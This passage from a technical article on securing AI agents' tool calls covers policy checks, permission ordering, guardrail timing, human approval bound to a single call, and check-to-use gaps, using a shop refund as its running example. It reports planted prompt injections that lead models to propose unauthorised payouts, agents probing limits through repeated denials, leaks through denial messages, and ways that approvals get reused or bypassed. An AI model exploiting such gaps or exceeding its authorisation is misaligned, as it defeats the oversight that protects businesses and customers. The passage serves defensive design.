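Mellafe Zuvic tested the same call with and without these checks, using real LangChain tools connected to a mock merchant account. The fixed model output contained a call to change the merchant's payout account to one controlled by an attacker. LangChain's default dispatcher made the change. With ScopeGate in place, the authorisation check rejected the call before the tool ran because the new account wasn't on the approved list. A companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex.

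Because the proposed call was identical both times, the checks must have caused the difference. The comparison doesn't measure how often models propose such calls, but Mellafe Zuvic measured this in 27 models. When planted text presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task, cheaper models attempted it 60.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 18.9 percent for flagship models. In a replica of a payment agent, two of the cheaper models proposed an unauthorised payout in all ten of their trials. ScopeGate denied every unauthorised payout and allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test, though these samples are small.

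### LeanGuard's rules and their cost

ScopeGate mostly compares arguments with lists and limits. LeanGuard can also express conditions on the state of an order and on earlier events, such as "the agent must have looked up the order before changing it". It combines three kinds of rules:

```
allow ⇔ (p1 ∨ p2 ∨ …) ∧ (r1 ∧ r2 ∧ …) ∧ (¬f1 ∧ ¬f2 ∧ …) ∧ no errors
```

A call passes only if at least one permit (*p*) holds, every applicable requirement (*r*) holds, and no forbid (*f*) applies. For the refund, a permit could allow support agents to issue refunds, a requirement could be that the customer owns the order, and a forbid could block totals above $500. Even a broad permit can't override a requirement or a forbid. A call that no permit covers fails by default.

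Sankar and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers with shopping, flights and phone service. They wrote 45 rules for the agents' 43 tools. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without LeanGuard, with unexplained LeanGuard denials, and with LeanGuard denials plus an explanation of the broken rule.

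LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across its two conditions:

| Reason | Calls | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | 572 | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation |
| Invalid call | 551 | Using a tool on the customer's own device |
| Missing earlier step | 411 | Acting before identifying the customer |
| Prohibited by policy | 313 | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket |
| Wrong state | 157 | Requesting payment of a bill that isn't overdue |

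These categories overlap, so they add up to more than the total. A further 72 of the 1,702 calls failed because of faults in the software that connects LeanGuard to the benchmark. Of the stopped calls, 164 broke no rules except two that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the benchmark's written policy.

The number of stopped calls overstates the harm prevented, because many forbidden calls have no effect. When the researchers replayed the runs without LeanGuard, they found 312 invalid calls that had changed nothing. At least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 runs, had executed and changed the simulated records. Most of these skipped an earlier step or didn't fit the current state of the record. The true number may be higher, since the replay couldn't check whether customers had consented.

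With LeanGuard, no forbidden call executed. This confirms that the enforcement worked, but the same rules determined which calls ran and which counted as violations, so the result can't show whether the rules were right. A language model also judged the runs against the benchmark's written policy, which is a more independent but less reliable measure. It flagged 9.7 percent of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5 percent with LeanGuard's detailed denials.

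Task success on τ²-bench fell modestly, from 72.7 to 70.9 percent with detailed denials, a difference that could be due to chance, and to 68.9 percent with bare denials. Success on the shopping tasks fell most, from 73.9 to 66.0 percent with detailed denials. This may be partly because one of the two stricter rules allowed only one modification per order.

Success on harmless tasks fell much more on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where the agents had permission to read customers' records but not to change anything. It dropped from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, while the success rate of direct prompt injection dropped from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. A support agent with these permissions could look up the broken order but not refund it.

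Sankar and colleagues traced the 1,918 harmless cases that agents solved only without LeanGuard. In 992, LeanGuard had refused to register a medical patient, and in 810 it had blocked a change for which the agent had no permission or approval. Only 103 failed first because LeanGuard couldn't evaluate the call or determine its effect. The phone-service tasks rarely required changes, and success there stayed at about 75 percent while the direct attack rate fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. So most of the loss came from withholding permissions that the tasks needed, which also partly explains the low attack rates.

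A policy on tool calls also can't stop harm in the agent's written replies. An agent could tell the customer about a nonexistent refund policy without calling any tool. For attacks judged only on the text of a reply, the success rate fell from 41.0 to 30.2 percent.

### Order inside the policy step

The result can also depend on the order in which the manager applies its rules. The six stages of the Claude Agent SDK, listed earlier, differ in what they can do with a call. Anthropic documents a number of exceptions, but the main powers are these:

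| Stage | What it can do with a call |
|---|---|
| 1. Hooks | Deny it or pass it on |
| 2. Deny rules | Deny it, in every permission mode |
| 3. Ask rules | Send it to the callback for confirmation |
| 4. Permission mode | Approve it in a permissive mode, or pass it on |
| 5. Allow rules | Approve it |
| 6. Callback | Approve or deny whatever remains |

The callback often shows the call to a person. Deny rules are checked before anything that can approve a call, so neither a permissive mode nor an allow rule can override them.

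The documentation used to give a different order. In November 2025, Anthropic's *SDK Permissions* put allow rules before ask rules. Suppose a developer allowed `issue_refund` during testing, and a colleague later added a rule that requires confirmation for the same tool. A $120 refund matches both rules:

```
November 2025:   hooks → deny rules → allow rule matches → refund runs
Current order:   hooks → deny rules → ask rule matches → callback → person decides
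```

Under the older order, the colleague's rule has no effect on refunds. The current order is safer because a forgotten allow rule can't cancel a request for confirmation. The two pages show what Anthropic documented, but the software's behaviour may have changed at a different time.

Checks in the callback have a similar problem, because the callback only runs on calls that no earlier stage has decided. The TypeScript SDK now warns developers about two configurations that approve calls before the callback can check them: an allowed-tools entry that consists only of a tool's name, and the mode that bypasses permission prompts. The warning doesn't cover allow rules in settings files, and it doesn't block any calls.

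Anthropic advises developers to put any check that must run on every call in a hook at the first stage. A hook's denial holds even in the bypass mode. For a refund limit, the developer should also set the hook to block the call if the hook itself fails.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one that allows any Python program, and keeps narrower ones. Allow rules normally take effect before the model that reviews actions sees a call, so a rule that broad would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

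Some policy languages avoid the ordering problem. In Cedar, which AWS uses to check agents' tool calls, a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, whatever order they are written in. The order of requirements in LeanGuard's formula doesn't affect the result either. This makes it easier for several people to maintain the rules, because someone adding a prohibition doesn't need to know which rules come before it.

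### Guardrails that finish too late

A check can come first in the program and still finish after the tool has run. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that input guardrails in the Agents SDK, which inspect the user's first message, run in parallel with the model and its tools by default. If a guardrail triggers, it stops the run, but a tool may already have executed.

Suppose a guardrail needs 0.9 seconds to recognise a fraudulent request, and the model needs 0.5 seconds to propose a refund that requires no approval:

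```
Parallel:   0.0 s both start → 0.5 s refund runs → 0.9 s guardrail triggers
Blocking:   0.0 s guardrail starts → 0.9 s guardrail triggers → model never starts
```

In parallel mode, the guardrail detects the fraud 0.4 seconds after the money has gone. Blocking mode prevents this by waiting for the guardrail to finish before calling the model, but an honest customer waits 0.9 seconds longer for the model to start. When the guardrail triggers, blocking also saves the cost of running the model.

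Parallel checking works well enough for an agent that only answers questions, since the worst result is some wasted computation. For an agent that issues refunds, blocking mode seems worth the delay. But even in that mode, the input guardrail runs before the model has chosen an order or an amount, so it can't enforce the shop's limits.

Tool guardrails are better suited to this. They run before each call to the tool they protect, can reject that call, and delay only calls to that tool. OpenAI notes that they cover functions the developer defines as tools, but not its hosted tools or its built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and applying patches. Calls to those hosted and built-in tools need to be checked somewhere else.

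### Fixed rules and model classifiers

Fixed rules work best when someone can state the limit precisely. No argument from a customer will change the shop's $500 ceiling. In Uchibeke's contest, 74.6 percent of attempts succeeded when the policy permitted almost everything. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, despite a $5,000 prize. However, Uchibeke describes that policy as granting no capabilities and setting a limit of $0, so the result gives little evidence of how well a policy that permits useful transfers would resist such attempts.

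Many requests are harder to cover with rules. If a user asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, it's unclear whether this includes the copies on a shared server. A rule can forbid all deletions there, but it can't separate the ones the user wanted from the rest. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier model to review cases like this.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that combines the two approaches. Fixed rules first approve actions such as reading files and editing them inside the project. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or the tools' output, which could include text planted in web pages and files.

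Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In a later test with 1,053 paid testers, it blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6 percent. Anthropic ran or commissioned all these tests of its own product. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

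The shop should therefore keep firm limits, such as its $500 ceiling, in ordinary code that the classifier cannot override. For a shell command that no rule covers, a classifier that catches most dangerous actions is still much better than no check.

Fixed rules don't guarantee a better result, because the rules themselves can be wrong. Sankar and colleagues also ran τ²-bench with ToolSafe, which uses a model to check calls, and Progent, which enforces symbolic rules and relied on a Qwen model in this test. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.0 percent of runs without a guard, 1.6 percent with ToolSafe and 2.6 percent with Progent. Neither difference was statistically significant. LeanGuard's rate was zero, but it had an advantage because its own rules defined the violations.

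In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers narrow questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Fixed rules then use those answers to make the policy decision. The model can still misread the source of an argument.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark with open-ended tasks, ActGov cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 3.6–11.1 percent, depending on the model, to at most 0.7 percent. Success on tasks without attacks stayed the same for one model and fell by up to 17 percentage points for the others. The rules didn't transfer well to unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on a different benchmark, no attacks succeeded, but one model's success on ordinary tasks fell from 60 to 10 percent. A shop that adds new tools would have to update its rules too, or they might stop attacks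 mainly by blocking legitimate work.

### What a denial should reveal

LeanGuard's detailed denials helped agents correct their calls. Compared with bare denials, they raised the share of denied actions that agents later completed legitimately from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. They also reduced how often agents repeated the same call and were denied again, from 30 to 22 percent of denials. The gain is small, partly because many denied actions should never succeed.

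The largest model did worse with detailed denials than with bare ones, but the messages probably weren't the cause. In 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare denials, the run with detailed denials contained no denial. Something else must have caused the difference in those runs, such as the simulated customer's replies.

Explanations for denials can also reveal information. Suppose the shop denies a refund and tells the agent that the customer is under investigation for fraud. The agent could repeat this in its next message to the customer, even though it never had permission to read the fraud records. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) studies this kind of leak, in which an agent learns something from a denial and passes it on through a later, permitted call. Ordinary data tracking misses the leak because the agent never received the protected record.

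Chinaei's system records each denial as an event, links it to the next tool call, and denies that call too. In a hand-built scenario, it stopped the leak that a simpler tracking system missed. But the next call may be unrelated to the denial, and an agent may pass on the information several calls later. As Chinaei describes it, the rule would also block the corrected call that LeanGuard's feedback is supposed to produce. Applying the rule only to calls that send information outside the company would reduce this conflict but still miss delayed leaks.

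A simpler approach for the shop is to tell the agent what it can do next and keep the underlying facts in the trace, where staff can read them. The message "Ask the customer to confirm the amount" helps the agent and reveals almost nothing. "This refund needs a member of staff" works for the fraud case, as long as the shop uses the same message for other refunds it refers to staff. LeanGuard's detailed denials include a hint and the evidence behind the decision, and the shop could send only the hint.

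An agent learns from even a bare denial that a call is forbidden, and it can work out where the limits are from many attempts. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code therefore gives reasons for denials but limits the number of attempts. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the model and hands over to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. The session-wide count also catches an agent that spreads its attempts across several tools.

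## Asking for approval and binding it to one call

The policy check returned "ask" for the $120 refund, so the tool manager must show the call to a member of staff, wait for an answer, and make sure the answer applies only to this refund. Most commercial agents have a step like this. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of approval during a run in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined.

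### Which calls should reach a reviewer

A person should review a call if a mistake would be serious and software can't decide whether to allow it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The shop is less strict, since it refunds up to $50 without asking anyone. AWS wants ordinary code to sort the calls, since planted text could mislead a language model here too.

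A call's risk depends on its arguments as well as the tool. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a business system with 85 tools, 20 of which require approval. Each tool has a base risk level, which the system raises if, for example, a call affects more than ten records or can't be undone. A call that reaches "high" waits for a person to approve it.

Their system checks the arguments, the permissions and the risk before it asks anyone. To see what this order saves, suppose the shop's agents propose 200 high-risk calls in a week. Of these, 30 are invalid and another 50 are valid but forbidden, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each call:

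```
Approval first:  200 × 30 s              = 100 minutes
Approval last:   (200 − 30 − 50) × 30 s  =  60 minutes
```

These numbers are invented, but 30 seconds is realistic. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the median time per decision ranged from 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much information people saw.

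Besides wasting the 40 minutes, asking before the policy check means the reviewer would approve some refunds that the policy then blocks, and might conclude that the answers don't matter much. It would be worse if the manager treated an approval as permission to skip the policy. Participants in the experiment approved between 24 and 55 percent of the requests they should have refused. At those rates, reviewers would let through roughly 12 to 28 of the 50 forbidden calls.

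Invalid calls should go back to the model, since a reviewer can do little except reject a refund that has no order number.

### One approval for one call

An approval should cover exactly one call, and the manager has to enforce this, because a plain "yes" doesn't say what it refers to. The procedure has two halves, with a wait in between:

```
function ask(user, tool, args, facts):
    call   = freeze(user, session, tool.version, args)
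    digest = hash(call)
    card   = render(call, facts)         # not the model's description
    id     = store(call, digest, facts, expiry)
    pause the run and show the card

function resume(id, answer, call_to_run):
    saved = load(id)
    if answer is no or saved has expired:  refuse
    if hash(call_to_run) != saved.digest:  refuse
    if not mark_used(id):                  refuse    # someone used it already
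    continue with saved.call
```

The manager freezes the call by copying its canonical form, along with the user, the conversation and the pinned version of the tool, into a record that cannot be changed. It then computes a digest, or hash, of this record. Changing the amount from 120 to 121 produces a different digest. The record uses the canonical form because 120 and 120.0 are the same refund but would give different digests as raw text.

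Next, the manager's code builds the card the reviewer sees. If the model wrote it, the card could read "refund for a broken order" whether the amount was $12 or $400. The manager then stores the call and pauses. The stored call has to survive a restart, since the reviewer might not answer until the next day.

When the answer arrives, the manager compares the digest of the call it is about to run with the stored one, and runs the stored copy. Running the stored copy keeps the approved call intact, and the comparison also detects any change to the call during the wait. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that works this way. It runs only the stored call and refuses if the agent returns with different arguments.

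Finally, the manager marks the approval as used, in a single step that only one process can complete. Otherwise, two copies of a resumed run could both find the approval unused and both pay the customer. The manager should mark the approval before the payment. A crash between the two steps then leaves the customer without a refund, which a second approval can fix. In the reverse order, a crash after the payment would leave the approval valid for another $120.

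### OpenAI's pause and resume

OpenAI's Agents SDK shows what much of this looks like in a real product. A developer can mark a tool as always needing approval, or supply a function that decides from the arguments. The shop's function would return true for refunds above $50. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the steps that follow:

1. When the tool is about to run, the SDK evaluates the approval rule. If the call needs approval and nobody has decided yet, the SDK records a pending item instead of running the tool.
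2. At the end of the turn, the run pauses. It returns a list of all pending items, called interruptions, and a saved state.
3. The application shows each item to a person and marks it as approved or rejected. A rejection can include a message for the model.
4. The application passes the state back to the SDK, and the same run continues from where it stopped.

The application can convert the state to text, store it in a database and shut down while it waits. The text includes the application's own context data, so OpenAI warns developers not to put secrets in that data unless they want them saved too. A reviewer can also answer only some of the items. The calls with answers go ahead, and the rest stay pending.

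If the reviewer takes a long time to answer, the developer may update the agent in the meantime. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state, keeping the old and new SDK installed side by side, and sending each pending run to the version it started with. This addresses the same danger as pinning a tool definition.

OpenAI's sample program asks for approval by printing the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. It correctly takes these from the call rather than from the model's explanation, but a shop assistant would probably want something more readable. The SDK leaves the design of the approval card to the developer.

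A developer should be careful with the `alwaysApprove` option, which approves the same tool for the rest of the run. If a reviewer chooses it for the $120 refund, a later $450 refund in that run won't need approval. The saved state includes this decision, so it still applies after a restart.

### What an audit of ten runtimes found

Kodathala and colleagues compare approval with a second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone. They argue that an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent can't produce it, and only if it commits to the exact action that runs. They break this down into seven properties:

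| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer or reuse the approval |
| Binding | The call that runs is the call the person approved |
| Single use | Each approval expires and permits at most one execution |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the card from the call, and different calls give different cards |
| Verifiable record | An outsider can check which call the person's device signed |
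| Limited scope | A standing approval covers only what its terms allow |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't get approval by asking over and over |

They then ran test programs against nine agent runtimes to see how well existing software meets these requirements, and only reviewed the code of a tenth, OpenClaw. Some runtimes have two approval mechanisms and one has none, so the number of results varies between properties.

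They could measure binding in eight mechanisms. Three passed, including OpenAI's SDK, which rejects a resumed run if its arguments differ from the approved ones. Google's Agent Development Kit partly passed, because it rejects mismatched confirmations but trusts whatever is in its session database. The other four could run a call that nobody had approved. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes, and Pydantic AI runs those in the message history the caller sends. In CrewAI, a later hook can change a call after an earlier hook has approved it, and the change skips the checks.

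An earlier report listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9 as having this problem. Kodathala and colleagues repeated the test on 3.1.3 and found it there too, so a developer can't assume that a release is safe just because it is newer than the listed versions.

Five mechanisms, including OpenAI's, also failed to enforce single use. An approved call ran a second time after the testers restored an earlier copy of the run's state and resumed it. The approval is stored in that state, so restoring an older copy also restores the approval. This can happen without an attacker, for example when an operator restores a backup. A manager can avoid it by recording used approvals in a separate database.

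They could measure flooding in seven mechanisms, and none of these limited the number of approval requests within a run. In five runtimes, one model turn produced 20 pending approvals. From their reading of the code, no runtime produces a signed record that an outsider could verify. They left independence out of their counts because approval code that runs in the agent's own process automatically fails their definition of it.

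Developers can fix many of these defaults. A team could close several of the gaps by building its cards carefully, giving each approval its own identifier and resuming runs only from a trusted service.

### How binding and trusted cards changed the results

Kodathala and colleagues also measured how much each protection helps. No human participants took part. The approvers were 15 language models and simulated people that followed fixed rules with assumed error rates. The results show how the designs compare under those assumptions, but not how often a real reviewer would catch a bad request.

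Binding each approval to one call gave the clearest result. When something changed a call after approval or reused an old approval, a system without binding ran the wrong call every time, but the researchers' gateway never did. They expected this, because an approval that names one call can't be used for another.

Binding doesn't help if the reviewer approves the wrong call. In one set of tests, the agent gave a false description of its call, and a simulated reviewer compared the request with the user's task. The reviewer let through 54 percent of attacks when it saw only the agent's description, and 3 percent when it saw a card the gateway built from the call. Language models reviewing the requests caught 30 percent of attacks from the description and 98 percent from the card.

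The card helps only reviewers who read it. It included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and a simulated reviewer who always believed the agent still let 54 percent of the attacks through. Removing the box reduced this to 5 percent. The 15 language models did equally well with and without the box, but a shop has little reason to risk its staff believing the explanation, and could hide it until the reviewer asks for it.

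Leaving details off the card also made it less effective. When the card showed only the recipient and the amount, one type of simulated reviewer let through 20 percent of attacks, compared with 6 percent with the full card.

Showing more also led the language models to refuse some harmless requests. They refused 16 percent when they saw the card and none when they saw the agent's description. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test, because the models objected to sending messages that contained placeholder text. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2 percent.

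Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from moving approval to a second device. They compared approval on a phone with the same card on the agent's own machine, and the results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing approvals. A phone should help if an attacker controls the agent's machine, but the experiments never tampered with that machine's display, so they could not have shown this benefit. The phone's signature also provides the verifiable record that the audited runtimes lack.

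### What reviewers need to see

For evidence about people, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them 12 requests to approve or deny, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
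| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Seeing the exact arguments helped but wasn't enough, because some requests look fine on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, a few steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look ordinary. The last display also shows where the file's contents came from: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

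The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best one, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might have done worse in a real job, where unsafe requests are rare and it's easy to stop looking for them.

The refund card should therefore show what the customer paid, how much the shop has already refunded, and what that total will be after this refund, along with the order number and the $120. The manager has just looked up the payment and refund history for the policy check, so showing it requires no extra lookups.

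Shell commands need this treatment even more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and, in 31 of them, faults approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains.

### When the facts change during the wait

Even a perfectly bound approval can lead to a wrong payment, because the world doesn't stop while the reviewer decides. Suppose another process in the shop, such as a returns desk, can also issue refunds:

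```
10:00   Policy check: customer paid $120, refunded so far $0  → ask
10:05   Reviewer opens the card
10:20   Returns desk refunds $60 on the same order
10:30   Reviewer approves; digests match; manager pays $120
Total   $180 refunded on a $120 order
```

The call never changed, so its digest still matches, and the approval is genuine and unused. But the policy check relied on the shop having refunded nothing, which stopped being true ten minutes before the payment. Approval lengthens this check-to-use gap from milliseconds to minutes or days, because the call has to wait for a person.

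The remedy is to run the policy check again after the approval and before the payment:

```
fresh = policy(user, tool, saved.args, state, history)   # current facts
if fresh is deny:                       refuse
if the facts on the card have changed:  ask again
```

In the example, the fresh check refuses the call because $60 and $120 add up to $180, which is more than the customer paid. If the order hasn't changed, the check returns "ask" again, because $120 is still above $50. The stored approval already covers this, so the manager can go ahead.

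The last line covers changes that the policy permits but the reviewer might not. If the customer had paid $300, a total of $180 would be within the shop's limits. But the card the reviewer saw showed no earlier refunds, and the $60 may have been compensation for the same broken item. The manager should show the reviewer the new facts and let them decide again.

A tiny gap remains between the fresh check and the payment. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes closing it by making the check part of the operation that causes the effect. A database can do this by locking the order, checking the total and recording the refund in one transaction. At that moment, the approval must still be in force, the facts must still be current, and the call must match the approval exactly.

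A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose a reviewer approves the refund, the order changes, and a second reviewer approves the refund but then withdraws that approval. A careless program might check separately whether there is an approval that nobody has withdrawn and whether there is one based on the current order. The first approval would pass one check and the second would pass the other, even though nobody who has seen the current order still approves the refund.

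Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories describing failures like these in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, a toolkit for coding agents, both run approved calls without rereading the approval or the outside facts it depends on.

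The model can't be relied on to notice that an approval no longer applies. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with the authorisation rule stated in the prompt, then changed the approval or the facts partway through. Without a notification, all five went ahead in most cases, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. Prompt notifications prevented nearly all of the unauthorised actions for three of the models, but fewer for the other two. A check when the action takes effect works whatever the model does, and it added less than a millisecond compared with simpler authorisation code.

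Similar gaps also appear between one tool call and the next, with no reviewer involved. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied these using 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. They labelled 56 of the tasks as vulnerable, meaning that an early call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. They tried three defences:

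- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of calls. It detected 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14 percent of those in the agent's own plans.
- Combining the two calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, a difference of about three runs on 66 tasks. The combined tools had a much larger effect, shortening the gap between the check and the use by about 95 percent. Like the database transaction, they work because nothing slow happens in that gap.

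Human review can't be combined into a tool in this way. If a reviewer takes half an hour, the gap is about a thousand times as long as the 1.7 seconds Lilienthal and Hong measured. But the fresh check happens after the reviewer answers, so the manager can combine that check with the payment.

### Timeouts, edits and standing approvals

AWS recommends setting a time limit on approval requests, sending unanswered ones to a second reviewer, and finally falling back to a safe default, usually blocking the call. OpenAI likewise advises developers to fail closed if a review times out. If unanswered requests counted as approved, the shop would pay out the most refunds on its busiest days, when its staff had the least time to check them.

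An approval that arrives in time also needs an expiry date, because the run might not resume for days. The manager should fetch the payment key only after the approval, because a key fetched earlier may expire during the wait.

In Pan and Hou's system, the agent can work on other tasks while a request is pending and is notified when the reviewer decides, so one refund doesn't hold up the whole conversation. But while it waits, the agent can change the facts, for example by issuing an automatic $40 refund on the same order. The fresh check also covers this case.

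Reviewers sometimes want to change a call instead of approving or rejecting it. If the reviewer lowers the refund to $100, the digest no longer matches, and the old approval shouldn't apply. The changed call goes back through validation and policy like any other edit, and then needs a new card. The extra card is useful because only the reviewer can notice a slip that turns $100 into $110.

A standing approval lets a reviewer approve similar calls in advance. AWS accepts this for routine work if each approval is limited to a specific command, set of arguments or resource, and someone can revoke it. It advises against approving every future use of a tool. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway is stricter. It lets amounts vary up to a cap and text vary up to a set length, but it never lets the recipient vary. It also limits the number of uses, the total amount and how long the approval lasts.

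In their simulations, standing approvals helped careful reviewers and hurt careless ones. The success rate of attacks aimed at extending an approval to a new recipient fell from 20 to 0 percent with a reviewer who usually noticed differences. It rose from 30 to 70 percent with one who often approved without reading, because one careless click also approved the later calls.

### Reviewers who stop reading

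All of this assumes the reviewer looks at the card. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. Sixty-four percent of respondents often approved at least one kind without close review.

Developers who reviewed code carefully didn't seem to be much more careful about approvals. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, at 70 percent, than among those who didn't, at 43 percent. This difference remained when Wu and colleagues took account of how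 often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they approved.

These are self-reported habits, and approving a familiar test command without much thought can be sensible. Still, 21 percent said they often did this for secret or sensitive files. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were more careful with four of the more sensitive kinds of action. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because a comparison gives people something concrete to check. If so, that is another reason to put the order's totals on the refund card.

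Prompts also become less useful when there are too many. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of them. Some users respond by turning the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incident reports involved actions that the agent's software had approved automatically.

A manager can limit how often an agent asks for approval. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway allows one pending request per conversation, merges identical requests, and locks the agent out after three denials. Without these limits, a flood of requests always wore down one of their simulated reviewers. With them, the attack still succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time, because each remaining request gave the reviewer another chance to make a mistake.

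It's better to ask for approval less often, though fewer prompts aren't always safer. A system can reduce prompts by rejecting invalid and forbidden calls automatically and by letting harmless commands run in a sandbox without approval. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded 35 percent of the time when the system asked about everything, 62 percent when it asked about nothing, and 31 percent when it asked only about amounts and new recipients. In that last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that the system no longer asked about. The ranking changed with the assumptions about reviewer fatigue, so the small difference between 35 and 31 percent is weak evidence for asking selectively.

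### Whether approval can replace a policy

The main reason for a shop to keep its refund rules, even when staff can refuse any refund, is that an approval decides one call and sets no rule for the next. If the shop dropped most of its rules and sent every request to staff, two reviewers might give different answers to the same request, and one reviewer might answer differently at the end of a long shift.

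*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence for this. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or denied every action and blocked 60 percent of the unrequested ones. A second group relied on a model that passed doubtful actions to them, and blocked 54 percent. A third group set their own rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked 40 percent.

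The rules performed badly mainly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Yan can't fully explain why these participants approved more than the others did, and some of the actions were harmless, like phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Unlike an "ask" rule, the shop's $500 ceiling is a decision someone has already made, and it's the same for every customer.

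The reply is that reviewers know things that rules leave out. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting temporary files from a project folder, where the right decision depends on how the user works. Similarly, a shop assistant might know that a batch of mugs left the warehouse cracked, and approve a refund that would otherwise look odd. Wang and colleagues argue that better models wouldn't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the request.

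They also point out that companies have settled on human control. As of April 2026, none of their 21 systems relied on a model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. This is weaker support because it shows what companies sell, not what works best, and Claude Code has since made model review its default. The argument about missing context is stronger, though it applies only to reviewers who have that context and take the time to use it.

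The shop needs both, and each can improve the other. If staff approve nearly every refund between $50 and $80, the shop should consider raising its automatic limit to $80 so they can focus on harder cases. If they keep refusing refunds for the same reason, that reason should probably become a rule. But a reviewer shouldn't be able to approve a $700 refund from the card, however good the customer's story. If the ceiling is wrong, whoever is responsible for the policy should change it for every customer.

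## Preparing the sandbox and supplying credentials

A staff member has approved the $120 refund, and it has passed the policy check again. The refund tool can't issue it yet because it has no sandbox to run in and no key for the payment service. The tool manager provides both before dispatch.

### From a policy decision to a set of limits

A policy can return limits along with its answer, so that "allow" means "allow, with access to these files and this network address". Suppose the shop's agent also has a tool called `convert_photo`, which converts a customer's picture of a broken mug to a standard format. The two tools need quite different limits:

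| Limit | `issue_refund` | `convert_photo` |
|---|---|---|
| Files | None | Read this photo, write to one temporary folder |
| Network | The payment service | None |
| Processes | Can't start other programs | Can start the image converter |
| Time | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |

The manager can set most of these limits from the tool's name, but the photo's path comes from the arguments, so it can't finish that sandbox until it has validated the call. The time limit is weaker than the others because stopping a slow tool doesn't undo what it has already done. If the refund tool hasn't returned a result after ten seconds, the customer may or may not have been paid.

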